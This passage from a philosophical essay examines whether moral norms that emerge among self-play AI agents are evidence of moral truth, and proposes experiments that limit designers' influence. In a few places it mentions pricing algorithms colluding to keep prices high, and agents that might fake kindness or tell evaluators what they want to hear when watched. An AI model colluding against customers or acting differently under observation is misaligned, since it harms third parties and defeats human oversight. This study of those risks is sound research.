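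This is a real convention that the designers did not choose, much like the blue berries in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment. It has no moral content, since any other name would have served as well. Suppose instead that the two options were "divide it equally" and "the stronger takes everything", with the same points for matching. The agents would understand the words and probably prefer equality at first. Even a weak preference could decide the outcome. If each of 101 agents has a 55% chance of first choosing equality, independently of the others, and everyone then adopts the majority's choice, equality wins about 84% of the time. With 1,001 agents, it wins over 99% of the time.

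An observer might report that a thousand agents had negotiated their way to fairness, even though they had invented only the agreement and inherited its content. Replacing the two phrases with meaningless symbols would help to show where equality's advantage came from. If equality lost its advantage, the advantage had come from the words. Otherwise, something in the payoffs or the learning procedure would have to explain it, and the experiment would raise the same questions as the fishery.

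### Filtering out moral text

Developers could try to remove moral text from the pretraining data. Filtering can work for a well-defined subject. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing text about dangerous biology left models with little knowledge of it, even after considerable further training on such text, and did not noticeably damage their other abilities. The models could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt.

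Morality is much harder to isolate. A filter could remove philosophy books, sermons and advice columns, but the remaining text would still contain words like "murder", "betray", "generous" and "cruel", which both describe an act and evaluate it. Stories show which characters readers should admire, laws attach longer sentences to some acts than to others, and obituaries praise people for their kindness. A model could learn a good deal of human morality from these patterns without reading any explicit moral statements.

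The amount of text makes this worse. Suppose a training set has 10 trillion words, 5% of them are in passages with some moral evaluation, and a filter catches 99% of those. Five billion words of moral material would remain, more than a person could read in 70 years at eight hours a day. ICM or a similar method could then look for whatever pattern was left.

A stricter filter that removed every trace of moral evaluation would leave the model unable to understand the question "Is theft wrong?", so someone would have to teach it what "wrong" means. Examples of wrong acts would be human moral data. A definition such as "causing needless suffering" would give the model part of a moral theory, and calling an act "theft" in a prompt would already imply that it was wrong.

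Partial filtering may still be useful. For instance, developers could remove everything about the treatment of animals from the training data and see whether the model objects to cruelty towards them based on what it has read about people. If it does, that would suggest that concern for animals follows from principles humans apply to one another. That could matter in an argument with someone who accepts those principles, although the principles would still have come from human writing.

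## What an emergent norm could be evidence of

Suppose that teams from different backgrounds built very different worlds, rewards and learning procedures, and that in nearly all of them the agents came to divide food equally and to fine any agent that took more. Suppose also that no team wanted this result and that each reported every run. The probability *s* that the designs merely reproduced the human view would then be low. The value of the agents' agreement would still depend on *r*, the probability that they endorse a true claim, and *f*, the probability that they endorse a false one. Nobody can estimate those without some idea of what makes a moral claim true, and philosophers disagree about that.

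### Stable, beneficial and right

Agents' convergence on a norm is most directly evidence that the norm is stable. Researchers can confirm its stability by inserting agents that break it. To find out whether the norm benefits the agents that follow it, they have to compare each agent's reward under that norm with its reward under other norms. Neither test settles whether the norm is right, as some norms in earlier experiments illustrate.

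| Norm | Stable? | Good for the agents that follow it? | Who might object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents in the orchard shoot one another | Yes | No, they would collect more if some held their fire | The agents themselves |
| Two pricing algorithms keep prices high | Yes | Yes | Customers |
| Lower-ranked agents yield to higher-ranked ones | Yes | Not for the agent at the bottom | The agent at the bottom |

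A norm can also be right without benefiting everyone who follows it. For example, a rule that requires healthy fishers to feed a sick one leaves the healthy fishers with less food. Inferring that a norm is right because it is stable or beneficial requires a further premise, and that premise is different for each view of morality.

### If moral facts are facts about cooperation

Some philosophers identify moral facts with facts about what makes cooperation work. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that moral truths are maxims that belong to nearly optimal sets of norms. Such a set would help a group gain a lot from cooperation and share the gains fairly enough that almost everyone has an incentive to continue. Whether a set would do this depends on what people are like and how they live, not on anyone's opinion of it. Different sets may suit groups of different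 sizes and ways of life.

Simulations are most useful if this view is correct. In the invented fishery, each agent lands 10 fish if all five hold back and 8 if they all overfish. If a realistic model of human fishing gave similar figures, and restraint could last, the model would have measured much of the reason why these fishers should hold back. There would also be reason to expect *r* to exceed *f*, because norms that help cooperation often increase rewards, and training favours behaviour that increases rewards.

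But the evidence would be the measured catch, not the agents' adoption of the norm. Training favours whatever benefits an individual agent given what the others do, so a population can settle on a norm that leaves them all worse off. Sterelny and Fraser observe the same problem among people. Once a community has a default way of acting, its members have an incentive to conform even if the default damages cooperation. In a community that forbids men and women to mix socially, for instance, anyone who ignores the rule seems weird and unpredictable. Moral norms also help people coordinate and show loyalty to a group, and they can do both without being true, so Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality. Researchers who accept their view should therefore use the agents more to compare how well many norms work, including norms that no population reached, than as a source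 of testimony about which norms are right.

Sterelny and Fraser also distinguish useful beliefs from beliefs that track some feature of the world. Some Amazonian peoples forbid pregnant women to eat fish that feed on other fish. The taboo is useful because these fish contain high concentrations of toxins, but it is rigid. If people could recognise the toxin and avoid it wherever it occurred, their practice would be much more flexible, even if they explained the danger by magic. The agents in the berry experiment learned only rigid avoidance, and would presumably have kept avoiding the taboo colour if the poison had moved to berries of another colour.

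Curry's *Morality as Cooperation* proposes a related theory that human morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. To test it, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. The moral evaluations they found of these behaviours were uniformly positive. The University of Oxford's *About the Lab* page reports further support from a study that used software to code the records of another 196 societies. The economist Ken Binmore similarly treats fairness norms as a group's way of choosing among the many equilibria available to it.

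If self-play agents kept developing Curry's seven behaviours, this would suggest that the behaviours solve general problems and are not peculiar to human psychology. But the theory also counts as moral some behaviour that admirers of self-play might prefer to leave out. Curry and colleagues regard deferring to the stronger party as a form of cooperation because it avoids a damaging fight. They also describe dividing a resource in proportion to bargaining power as one way to resolve a dispute, which gives equal shares only when the parties are equally powerful. By this standard, the dominance hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues observed look like morality rather than a fault in the simulation.

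The theory gives grounds for condemning price collusion. Curry and colleagues hold that cooperative behaviour is bad when it comes at the expense of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. The hierarchies are harder to condemn on these grounds, because taking turns would have given the agents the same total reward.

Curry and colleagues measured what societies *consider* good, and a critic of deference could accept all their data and still think those societies were mistaken. Sterelny and Fraser, by contrast, claim that facts about cooperation make moral claims true, so they have to defend that claim. They argue that, in favourable cases, people adopt moral beliefs because the beliefs are true, and then succeed in social life because of those beliefs. They conjecture that if cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishment, we would have responded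 to cruelty differently.

They mean this to show that moral opinion responds to the facts about cooperation. Other readers may conclude that cruelty would still have been wrong, however useful, and that the theory must be incomplete. Designers could build such a world by making mild punishments ineffective, and agents there might well learn to punish cruelly. The experiment would show what cooperation required in that world, but supporters and critics would still disagree about whether the punishments were right.

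### If moral truths have no causal influence

*Non-naturalist realists* think that moral truths hold independently of all our attitudes, cannot be reduced to natural facts and do not cause anything. Their view fits the common conviction that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it and it helped them cooperate. They often compare moral truths to mathematical ones, such as the fact that there is no largest prime number, which holds whatever people believe and does not cause anything.

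This independence makes it hard to explain how anyone comes to know moral truths. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, presents the evolutionary debunking argument as a choice between two unattractive options. One is that natural selection's influence on our values had no relation to moral truth, in which case most of our moral judgements are probably mistaken. The other is that evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, which Street argues is unacceptable as a scientific explanation.

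Realists have several replies to evolutionary debunking arguments. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues against the three main objections to the view that moral attitudes track moral facts. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma gives realists no new worries about knowledge, whether a certain normative claim is true or false. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary hypotheses behind debunking arguments are plausible.

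This last reply doesn't apply to self-play agents. Human values evolved long ago, and the evidence of how they did is incomplete, but researchers write the agents' reward and can record every change that training makes. They can therefore look for a link between reward and moral truth.

In the fishery, the program calculates rewards from fish and fines, so moral truths don't shape the norm by directly affecting the reward. Two programmers who disagreed about whether overfishing is wrong would get the same results from the same code, whichever of them was right.

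Another is that the reward stands for something good. The philosopher David Enoch defends realism about human morality this way. He argues that evolution pushed our ancestors towards judgements that promote survival, and survival is at least somewhat good, so their judgements were roughly on track even though moral truth had no influence on them. Collecting simulated fish isn't good for anyone, as far as we know. If designers instead rewarded a realistic measure of human welfare, the agents might find norms that promote it. But the agents would only have worked out how to increase welfare, because the designers would have supplied the premise that it is good.

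General reasoning ability is a more promising link. Natural selection almost certainly didn't favour people for proving theorems about prime numbers, but it gave them abilities they later used to prove them. Agents that learned to reason well for the sake of reward might likewise discover moral truths that had never affected their reward. But mistakes in counting usually reduce a fishing agent's catch, so training can correct them, whereas it would correct a false belief about fairness only if that belief happened to reduce the catch too. Mathematical proofs also need axioms, and it is unclear where a reward-trained agent would get moral ones. The agents in the experiments described so far don't do this kind of reasoning.

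If none of these links holds, *r* equals *f*, and convergence is not evidence that the norm is right. It might even weaken the case for realism. A realist might argue that moral facts best explain why so many societies value fairness. If agents trained only on fish and fines came to behave fairly too, there would be a competing explanation that needs no moral facts. Sterelny and Fraser describe a similar argument about religion. If belief in watchful gods promotes cooperation, that could explain the belief whether or not any gods exist. A competing explanation of fairness would remove one reason for believing in moral facts, though it wouldn't prove that there are none.

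### If moral truth depends on attitudes, or there is none

Street avoids her own dilemma by rejecting realism. On one view she describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they do in *reflective equilibrium*, roughly after thinking their values through and making them fit together. A person can therefore be wrong about their own reasons, but not by a standard independent of everything they value or would value.

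On such a view, the norms of agents whose rewards differ from what people care about are evidence only about those agents. If a fishing agent learns to let sick agents starve, that is not evidence that people should let the sick starve, because people care about the sick and the agent cares, at most, about fish. It is also doubtful that the agent makes the relevant kind of judgement. Street distinguishes full evaluative judgements, which involve reflecting on and questioning a judgement, from more basic tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its young, and a trained policy at best resembles the bird's tendency.

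Convergence could still be evidence of a moral requirement if the agents' rewards differed enough. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue that certain moral requirements apply to anyone who acts for reasons, whatever else they value. If agents that collected fish, explored caves or built towers all learned not to attack one another, a Kantian might see this as support for that view. But nearly every goal is easier to pursue without being attacked, so each kind of agent could have adopted the norm for selfish reasons. The result would be better evidence that the norm is widely useful than that even an agent strong enough to ignore it has a reason to follow it.

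*Error theorists* believe that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts and that there are no such facts. For them, convergence shows only which norms are stable. This could still be useful to people who want to live together, and it might help explain why humans have the moral beliefs they do.

Someone who is unsure which view is right can give convergence some weight. Suppose she assigns a 30% probability to the view that moral facts are facts about cooperation and 70% to non-naturalist realism, and is 50% confident in a moral claim on either view. On the cooperation view, she thinks the agents have an 80% chance of endorsing the claim if it is true (*r* = 0.8) and a 20% chance if it is false (*f* = 0.2). On the realist view, she thinks both chances are 50%. The overall probability that the agents endorse the claim is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 if it is true, and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7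 × 0.5 = 0.41 if it is false. Their endorsement therefore raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to 59%. It doesn't change the probabilities she assigns to the two views, because the agents had a 50% chance of endorsing the claim on each.

### Would competing agents develop recognisable values?

The convergence discussed so far is hypothetical. In a keynote talk at the Post-AGI Workshop, Millidge (2025) gave reasons to expect something like it among competing AI systems. He was responding to the worry that competition would eliminate every value except the pursuit of power and resources. He pointed out that human values also evolved under harsh competition. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who don't, but it needs ways to deal with cheats. Friendship helps individuals get support when they are in trouble, anger leads people to punish those who break the social contract,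 and envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful. Rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for people who can't work out the consequences of every theft. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks AI societies might develop it too, perhaps along with values similar to ours.

He expects this only if the agents have roughly equal power, gain from working together, have some way to prevent cheating, remember past encounters and communicate well. They also need limited computing power, since an agent that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it would not need a general rule against it. Self-play experiments can test these conditions. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms provide some support for the memory condition, because their cooperation nearly disappeared when the researchers removed their memory.

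Several readers objected in comments on the talk. One thought that evolution could have produced social animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People easily drop useful habits when circumstances change, so an agent that was friendly only for the benefits might betray its allies as soon as friendship stopped helping it. This commenter also denied that competition, or any other natural force, systematically produces goodness. A third could imagine a society of machines with analogues of trust and affection, but saw no good reason to be confident that it would include humans.

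In his reply, Millidge says that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but he concedes that it doesn't always and that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans. This makes his position more plausible but less useful to anyone who wants to treat self-play agents as independent moral reasoners. If competition produces good values only in some circumstances, we have to know which ones, and we can't identify them unless we can already recognise good values.

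Railton bases a more optimistic argument on how children learn. An infant that trusted no one without proof of their reliability could never collect that proof, so infants trust by default and become more selective with experience. They also cooperate by default, and in their second year will help a stranger finish a task without promise of reward. Since people learn so much from one another, Railton regards the ability to cooperate as part of general intelligence. He suggests that an AI system's sensitivity to ethical considerations might likewise be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. As suggestive evidence, he cites research linking psychopathy to poor attention, weak impulse control and difficulty foreseeing bad outcomes.

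If Railton is right, learning to understand and work with others could link reward to moral truth in a way that simple reward-seeking does not. His informal polls of students suggest that moral judgement is partly about whom to trust. About 60–70% say it would be wrong to save five workers from a runaway trolley by beckoning a man onto the track, where the trolley kills him. But 70–90% approve when someone waves the five workers off the track and a bystander who sees the signal steps onto it and dies. Most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning the man, but not for waving to the workers. Agents that could choose their partners might have reason to make similar distinctions.

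However, the evidence about psychopathy comes from human brains, and abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. The pricing algorithms sustained cooperation without any sign of ethical sensitivity. An agent can also be a trustworthy partner while ignoring everyone who isn't a potential partner. Railton says that humans' ability to work together explains why they could overrun the planet while chimpanzees may disappear from the wild. This is a discouraging precedent for his suggestion that superintelligent machines would find humans more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", because humans would need to have something to offer them.

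### Agents that cannot reciprocate

The philosopher David Gauthier developed a rigorous version of the idea that morality rests on mutual benefit. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that rational people would accept moral constraints as part of a bargain that leaves each of them better off. To find the fair bargain, he compared each party's *relative concession*:

(highest claim − share received) / (highest claim − payoff without a bargain).

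The parties should choose the bargain that minimizes the largest relative concession. Suppose fisher A catches 6 fish alone and fisher B catches 2, but together they catch 20. A can claim at most 18, because B would refuse less than 2, and B can claim at most 14, because A would refuse less than 6. If A receives 12 and B receives 8, A's relative concession is (18 − 12)/(18 − 6) = 1/2 and B's is (14 − 8)/(14 − 2) = 1/2. Any other division would require a larger relative concession from one of them.

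Now suppose an injury leaves B unable to fish or help A. B would get nothing without a bargain, and cooperation produces no gain to divide, so the most B can claim is zero. Its share falls from 8 fish to none, although it needs food as much as before. Gauthier accepted this kind of consequence and placed animals and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

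In 1990, Allen Buchanan called such theories "justice as self-interested reciprocity" and, like other philosophers, objected that they leave people who can't contribute with a claim only to charity (Lister, 2010, *Justice and Reciprocity*). The alternative, which Buchanan called subject-centred justice, bases people's claims on facts about them, such as their needs, rather than what they can do for others. He has also argued that who can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. This applies directly to simulations, because designers decide what the agents can do. If every job in the fishery requires hauling a heavy net, a weak agent has nothing to offer, but it might contribute as much as any other if the designers let it use a fishing line.

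Other philosophers have tried to give reciprocity a better foundation than self-interest. Allan Gibbard proposed that people could be committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well, but Brian Barry replied that this still excludes people who can't return a benefit. Jonathan Quong would protect them through a separate duty to aid people in distress. Lister instead distinguishes people who are unwilling to reciprocate from those who are unable to, such as some severely disabled people, because only the unwilling fail to respect others as equals. He adds that some duties don't depend on reciprocity, such as not torturing people and rescuing them from drowning when it takes little effort or risk.

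An agent rewarded only for its own catch has no reason to make Lister's distinction between neighbours that are unable to return a favour and those that are unwilling, because both add the same number of fish to its catch.

Self-play agents could still protect a weaker neighbour if the stronger agents punished one another for failing to. Suppose five agents that fish each give one fish a day to a sixth that can't, and any agent may take three fish from a fisher that refuses. A fisher loses one fish by giving and three by refusing, so the norm can last. But the same penalty could enforce a norm of driving the sixth agent away, and nothing in the fishers' rewards favours protecting it. If the learning procedure kept whichever norm left the five fishers with more fish, it would eliminate the protective one.

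Agents might also protect the helpless because they can't tell who is helpless. In the earlier ten-round games, agents learn to cooperate with everyone if more than 90% of partners retaliate, so they also spare the few that never do. But if helpless partners had a visible mark, an agent that learned what it meant would defect against them in every round and earn 40 points instead of 30.

None of the self-play experiments described so far has produced a norm that protects those who can't reciprocate, except where the designers rewarded agents for helping, as they did with the RAWL·E and kindness agents. A norm of caring for the helpless would therefore be more surprising than another norm of sharing among equals, and harder to explain by mutual advantage.

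The absence of such a norm is not evidence that we owe the helpless nothing. Agents that learn only from what others can do for them or to them probably won't develop it, whether or not we owe the helpless anything, so *r* and *f* are both close to zero for this claim.

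## Experiments that would reduce the designers' influence

In the experiments described so far, designers could influence the result through the environment, the reward, the learning procedure and the evaluation. No experiment can remove that influence, because somebody has to build the experiment, but a better one could reduce the influence and measure it. Suppose researchers want to know whether agents will develop a sharing norm, in which any agent with a good catch feeds a neighbour that has caught nothing.

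### An experiment in five steps

Before training, the researchers write down what would count as the norm. They might require that, in the last tenth of training, agents with at least five fish give one to a neighbour with none on 80% of occasions. They might also insert an agent that refuses to give and require that the others' responses leave it worse off. They should also register the opposite pattern, in which agents take fish from neighbours that have few. If sharing emerged in 40% of worlds and robbery in 45%, reporting only the sharing would be misleading.

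The researchers also have to say what failure would mean for the claim that agents ought to share. The person in the previous section whose confidence in a claim would rise from 50% to 59% if the agents endorsed it must let that confidence fall to 41% if they don't. Someone who would become more confident after a success but no less confident after a failure is reasoning inconsistently, since they could expect to gain confidence just by running the experiment. Writing all this down in advance weakens the evaluation path, because nobody can redefine sharing after seeing the results. But the researchers still chose to study sharing, probably because they approve of it.

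Next, a program generates the worlds, so that nobody can pick maps that give the results they want. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) did this on a large scale at DeepMind in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Their environment, XLand, builds landscapes from ready-made tiles, places objects in them and gives each of up to three players a goal. A goal is a combination of physical facts, such as being near a purple sphere, and a player earns 1 point for each time step in which its goal is met. In hide and seek, one player has to see the other, who has to stay out of sight. An agent trained on 700,000 games scored points in every test level that a human could solve, including games of capture the flag, which it had never played.

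Many systems of this kind also choose which worlds an agent should train in next. This technique is called *unsupervised environment design*, and Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced it in 2020. In the notation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a world has free parameters θ, and V^θ(π) is the reward that policy π can expect there. One common method favours worlds with high *regret*:

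regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V^θ(π′) − V^θ(π).

Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. If the agent catches 4 fish where the best policy would catch 10, its regret is 6. If the water contains no fish, its regret is 0, so the program doesn't spend training time there.

Worlds that are good for teaching agents are a poor sample for counting norms. Once agents have learned to rob a helpless neighbour as profitably as possible, that world drops out of training because their regret is 0. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists several other selection rules, which would favour other worlds, including one based on how much an agent can learn from a world. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026), a teacher program generates worlds to suit what the agent can already do. A program may also keep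 choosing worlds that are very similar. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes methods that counter this by measuring how different or how novel each world is, though someone has to decide which differences to measure.

The researchers should therefore count norms only in worlds they drew at random before training. This is practical. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that DeepMind drew a large pool of tasks in advance for XLand's successor. Generating worlds automatically reduces the designers' influence through the environment, but the program can combine only the ingredients they gave it.

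The researchers then vary the rewards, the discount factor, the way agents meet and the learning algorithm. Four rewards, three discount factors, four ways of meeting and three algorithms make 144 combinations. Testing each in 50 worlds would take 7,200 training runs, so most teams would have to test a random selection. If sharing emerged in 70% of runs with patient agents and 10% with impatient ones, the team would know that the result depended heavily on the discount factor, which it had chosen.

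Varying these settings reduces the designers' influence through reward and learning, because researchers would notice if a single choice produced the overall result. They still decide which options to include, and neither a selfish reward nor one for the group's total catch is neutral.

After training, evaluators label recordings of the agents without knowing the hypothesis or how the researchers built each world. The recordings should show plain shapes, and the labels should be descriptive, such as "moves an object to another agent". Two evaluators might agree on 90% of the clips. But if each labels 20% of them as transfers, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, gives

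(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Blind labelling makes selection by label harder. It doesn't eliminate the problem, because evaluators may guess the hypothesis, and somebody still has to decide that a transfer of fish counts as support for a moral claim.

Finally, the researchers publish every run, including crashes and runs they stopped early. Readers can then see how often the norm failed to appear, which weakens the part of the learning path that depends on choosing between runs. But teams usually test a simulation before the official experiment and may adjust it until the agents behave sensibly, so they should publish those trials too. Even a complete record would leave out any worlds that nobody thought to build.

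### Worlds built to favour a norm and worlds built to prevent it

Researchers can measure the designers' influence directly by recruiting teams that want opposite results. In an invented example, twenty teams each build 100 worlds. Ten teams try to build worlds in which sharing will emerge, and the other ten try to build worlds in which it won't. Evaluators who don't know which team built which world find a sharing norm in 90% of the first group's worlds and 30% of the second's.

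Design therefore changes the result by 60 percentage points. That figure is somewhat uncertain because worlds from the same team resemble each other, so the experiment has 20 independent units rather than 2,000. If the teams' rates within each half had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 19 points.

The average success rate across the two groups depends on how many teams favoured the norm, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that sharing emerges in 60% of worlds. If a fraction *w* of the teams had favoured the norm, the average would be 30% + 60% × *w*, or 75% with three favouring teams for every preventing one. Most published experiments come from teams that hope to see cooperation, so their average success rate may reflect who does this research more than how readily sharing emerges.

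The remaining 30% shows that the designers' intentions can't fully explain the norm, since it emerged in 300 worlds whose designers were trying to prevent it. This is more impressive than the 90%. But it doesn't show that sharing would emerge in 30% of worlds if nobody were trying to influence the outcome. Suppose that a favouring team's design forces the norm to appear with probability *a*, that a preventing team's design blocks it with probability *b*, and that otherwise it emerges with probability *q*. Then

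0.9 = *a* + (1 − *a*)*q* and 0.3 = (1 − *b*)*q*.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so very different values fit the same results.

| Preventing designs that block the norm (*b*) | Favouring designs that force it (*a*) | Rate in the other worlds (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 30% |
| 30% | 83% | 43% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |

The preventing teams may simply have been bad at their task. A third group of teams, asked to build interesting worlds and told nothing about sharing, would help to estimate *q*. Their values could still influence their worlds unintentionally, but they wouldn't be aiming for a particular result.

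The researchers should also look at what the 300 worlds have in common. If most came from two or three teams, those teams probably made a mistake. If they came from all ten, and in nearly all of them catches depended on luck and the same agents met repeatedly, the obvious explanation is that sharing works as insurance, because an agent that feeds an unlucky neighbour today may need feeding tomorrow. The researchers could test this by visibly marking some agents and making them permanently unable to fish. If the others stopped feeding the marked agents, the norm was insurance rather than care for the hungry.

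Even if sharing survived that test, *q* would be only the rate at which the norm emerges when the designers neither force nor block it. The earlier model of agreement requires two such rates, *r* if the moral claim is true and *f* if it is false. The experiment measures only one of them, and we cannot tell from the result which one it is.

### No set of worlds is neutral

Someone also chose the program that generates the worlds. If the researchers choose it at random from a collection of programs, someone still chose the collection. This regress objection applies to real systems. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the goal of environment design as producing agents that can cope with all possible settings of a world's parameters, but the designers defined which settings are possible.

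XLand's worlds vary enormously, but their goals can be defined only in terms of being near, on, seeing or holding something, and the opposites of these relations. Each player has either a gadget that freezes an object for five seconds or one that removes an object or a player for three seconds. No player can starve, suffer a lasting injury or own anything. Goals refer only to the current state of the world, so no player's reward can depend on who picked up an object first or whose turn it is. Combining the same elements in more ways would not add these missing features.

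A complete list of ingredients would not solve the problem either, because someone has to decide how often each kind of world occurs. Suppose fish stocks take between 10 and 100 days to recover, and sharing emerges only when recovery takes more than 20 days. If a generator draws the number of days uniformly, sharing will emerge in 80/90, or 89%, of worlds. If it instead draws the percentage of the stock that recovers each day uniformly from 1% to 10%, sharing will emerge in only 4/9, or 44%. Both methods cover the same worlds, and neither is more neutral.

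A defender can answer that we don't need a neutral set of worlds. Engineers trust a lock more after skilled burglars have failed to open it, even if those burglars weren't a representative sample. Likewise, a norm gains support if people who want to discredit it try hard to find worlds in which it is rare and fail. An automatic search could help them by looking for those worlds instead of worlds with high regret.

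This answers part of the objection well. Let N(θ) be the share of runs in which the norm emerges in world θ. The average of N depends on how often the generator produces each world, but the minimum of N over all the worlds doesn't. If sharing emerged even in the world with the lowest N, it wouldn't matter whether the generator drew days or percentages.

The minimum still depends on which worlds the search may consider. Anyone can break a sharing norm by giving agents 10 points for letting a neighbour starve, or by making food so plentiful that nobody is ever hungry. Hardly any norm will survive if the search allows such worlds. To exclude them, the researchers need a rule, and a rule against "perverse" rewards would probably rely on the moral views the experiment was meant to exclude. Letting the people who try to break the norm write the rules would help, especially if some of them reject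 the moral claim.

A search can also fail even when some worlds do break the norm. If one world in 1,000 breaks it, a random search through 500 worlds has a 61% chance of finding none that do. A guided search should do better, but it can get stuck among similar worlds.

A more serious limit is that even an extremely stable norm can be wrong. A norm of giving food to any much stronger agent that demands it, for example, might survive almost any change to the rewards, the map or the learning algorithm. Surviving attacks lowers *s* but can leave *r* and *f* equal. The burglars' failure is good evidence about the lock because a lock is meant to keep burglars out, but it is much less clear that a moral norm is meant to survive in as many simulations as possible.

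### Sealed worlds and agents that revise their values

Two proposals would change the agents' situation more radically. In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, proposed a safety test in which advanced agents would grow up in sealed simulations, without knowing about our world or that they were in a simulation. Because the agents wouldn't know they were being watched, they would have no reason to fake kindness. Researchers could observe how they treated one another before deciding whether to trust such systems outside the simulation.

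Sealing the simulation would keep out human moral data and prevent capable agents from telling the evaluators what they want to hear. The simple agents in the fishery could not have done that, but more intelligent ones might. However, Cannell hoped to build in counterparts of human empathy and love and to improve the design through repeated testing. This is a reasonable plan for making kind machines, but it would produce poor moral evidence, because the designers would supply the motive and then keep the agents that displayed it.

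Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, is more directly interested in moral discovery. He asks how someone in the year 1500 could build an AI that tells people witch hunts are a terrible idea and convincingly explains why, even though many people around it believe the opposite. In his proposal, designers give an agent its initial values. The agent learns to use a private mental workspace by trial and error, much as it learns to move, and its reasoning there can change those values as well as how it pursues them. This agent exists only as a proposal, but of the agents considered so far, it would be the most likely to decide, through reasoning, to give up a rule that benefits it.

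The agent's initial values still come from the designers, which could determine where its reasoning leads. Campolo doubts that instincts are so decisive. He points out that some people care about the suffering of snakes and insects even though these animals repel them. Their reasoning overcame an instinct, but it may have done so by extending one human feeling, empathy, at the expense of another, disgust. It is harder to predict what an agent would conclude if it had never had either. Campolo thinks that if people who cared about others lost their empathy, they would find caring harder but would not stop completely.

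He also suggests that one way to create a moral agent would be to give it human biases, possibly many, and design it to work out ethics for itself. Elsewhere he considers educating such agents with ethical writing. Both ideas might make the agents wiser, but would also make them more like the people whose opinions they were supposed to check.

Researchers could combine the two proposals by filling a sealed world with agents that can revise their values, and giving different groups different initial values. If agents that began by valuing only their own catch and agents that began by enjoying others' losses all came to care about hungry neighbours, their initial values could not explain the agreement. Campolo has suggested experiments of roughly this kind, with different environments and starting biases, and says he doesn't know how much agreement to expect. The procedure for revising values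 would still influence every group. If it required agents to treat similar cases alike, for example, that requirement alone might produce impartiality.

The witch-hunt example is also an easier test than it looks, because today's designers know which answer they want. An agent that condemned witch hunts in a simulated 1500 might have got the answer from them. A question on which people have not yet changed their minds would be more informative, but nobody could mark the answer. Campolo's demand for a convincing explanation partly avoids this problem. If an agent produces a good argument that nobody had thought of, people can assess it for themselves, though they would have to use their own moral judgement, and it matters much less whether the agent was independent.

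### A test that withholds human talk of consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and her collaborator Edwin Turner have proposed a test for consciousness that also depends on keeping human ideas out. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) explain in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, researchers keep a highly intelligent AI "boxed", with no internet access and little information about consciousness or neuroscience, and ask it questions through a chat terminal, such as "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" People readily understand ideas like life after death and swapping bodies, supposedly because they are familiar with their own experience. If an AI that has never heard people discuss these ideas handles them just as easily, this counts under the test as sufficient evidence that it is conscious.

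The AI has to know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. To discuss deletion, it needs some idea of survival, and perhaps of fear or sadness. Udell and Schwitzgebel call the right amount of knowledge an "epistemic sweet spot". They assume for the sake of argument that researchers can find it and criticise the test on other grounds.

People want such a test because they worry that an AI could behave as if it were conscious without having the right internal processes. But if an AI passes, someone with that worry should still ask whether the process it used involves consciousness, since the AI might have learned to associate deletion with death and death with sadness, and answered accordingly. People who don't have the worry didn't need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the "audience problem".

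In a moral version, researchers would isolate agents that had learned to talk about fish, hunger and nets but had never encountered a human moral opinion. They might ask the agents, "Your neighbour can never fish again and can never repay you. Would you give it a fish if nobody could find out?" It may be even harder here to teach the agents enough language for the test without influencing their answers, because teaching them a word like "ought" would also teach them some human morality. The same problem arises with a language model trained on filtered text.

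This experiment also has the audience problem. The people who need it suspect that reward explains the agents' apparently moral behaviour. If a boxed agent says it would feed its neighbour, they can still suspect that training made giving a habit.

Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that a mechanical explanation doesn't always compete with a more interesting one. Neuroscientists might use a woman's brain processes to explain everything she says about her experience, but this would not show that she isn't conscious, because those processes would be closely connected with her consciousness. Similarly, if moral facts are facts about cooperation, an agent that shares because training made it sensitive to the benefits of cooperation is responding to something that makes sharing right. But if moral truths have no causal influence, they play no part in explaining why the agent shares. Whether the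 agent passes therefore depends on which theory of morality is correct, which the experiment can't settle.

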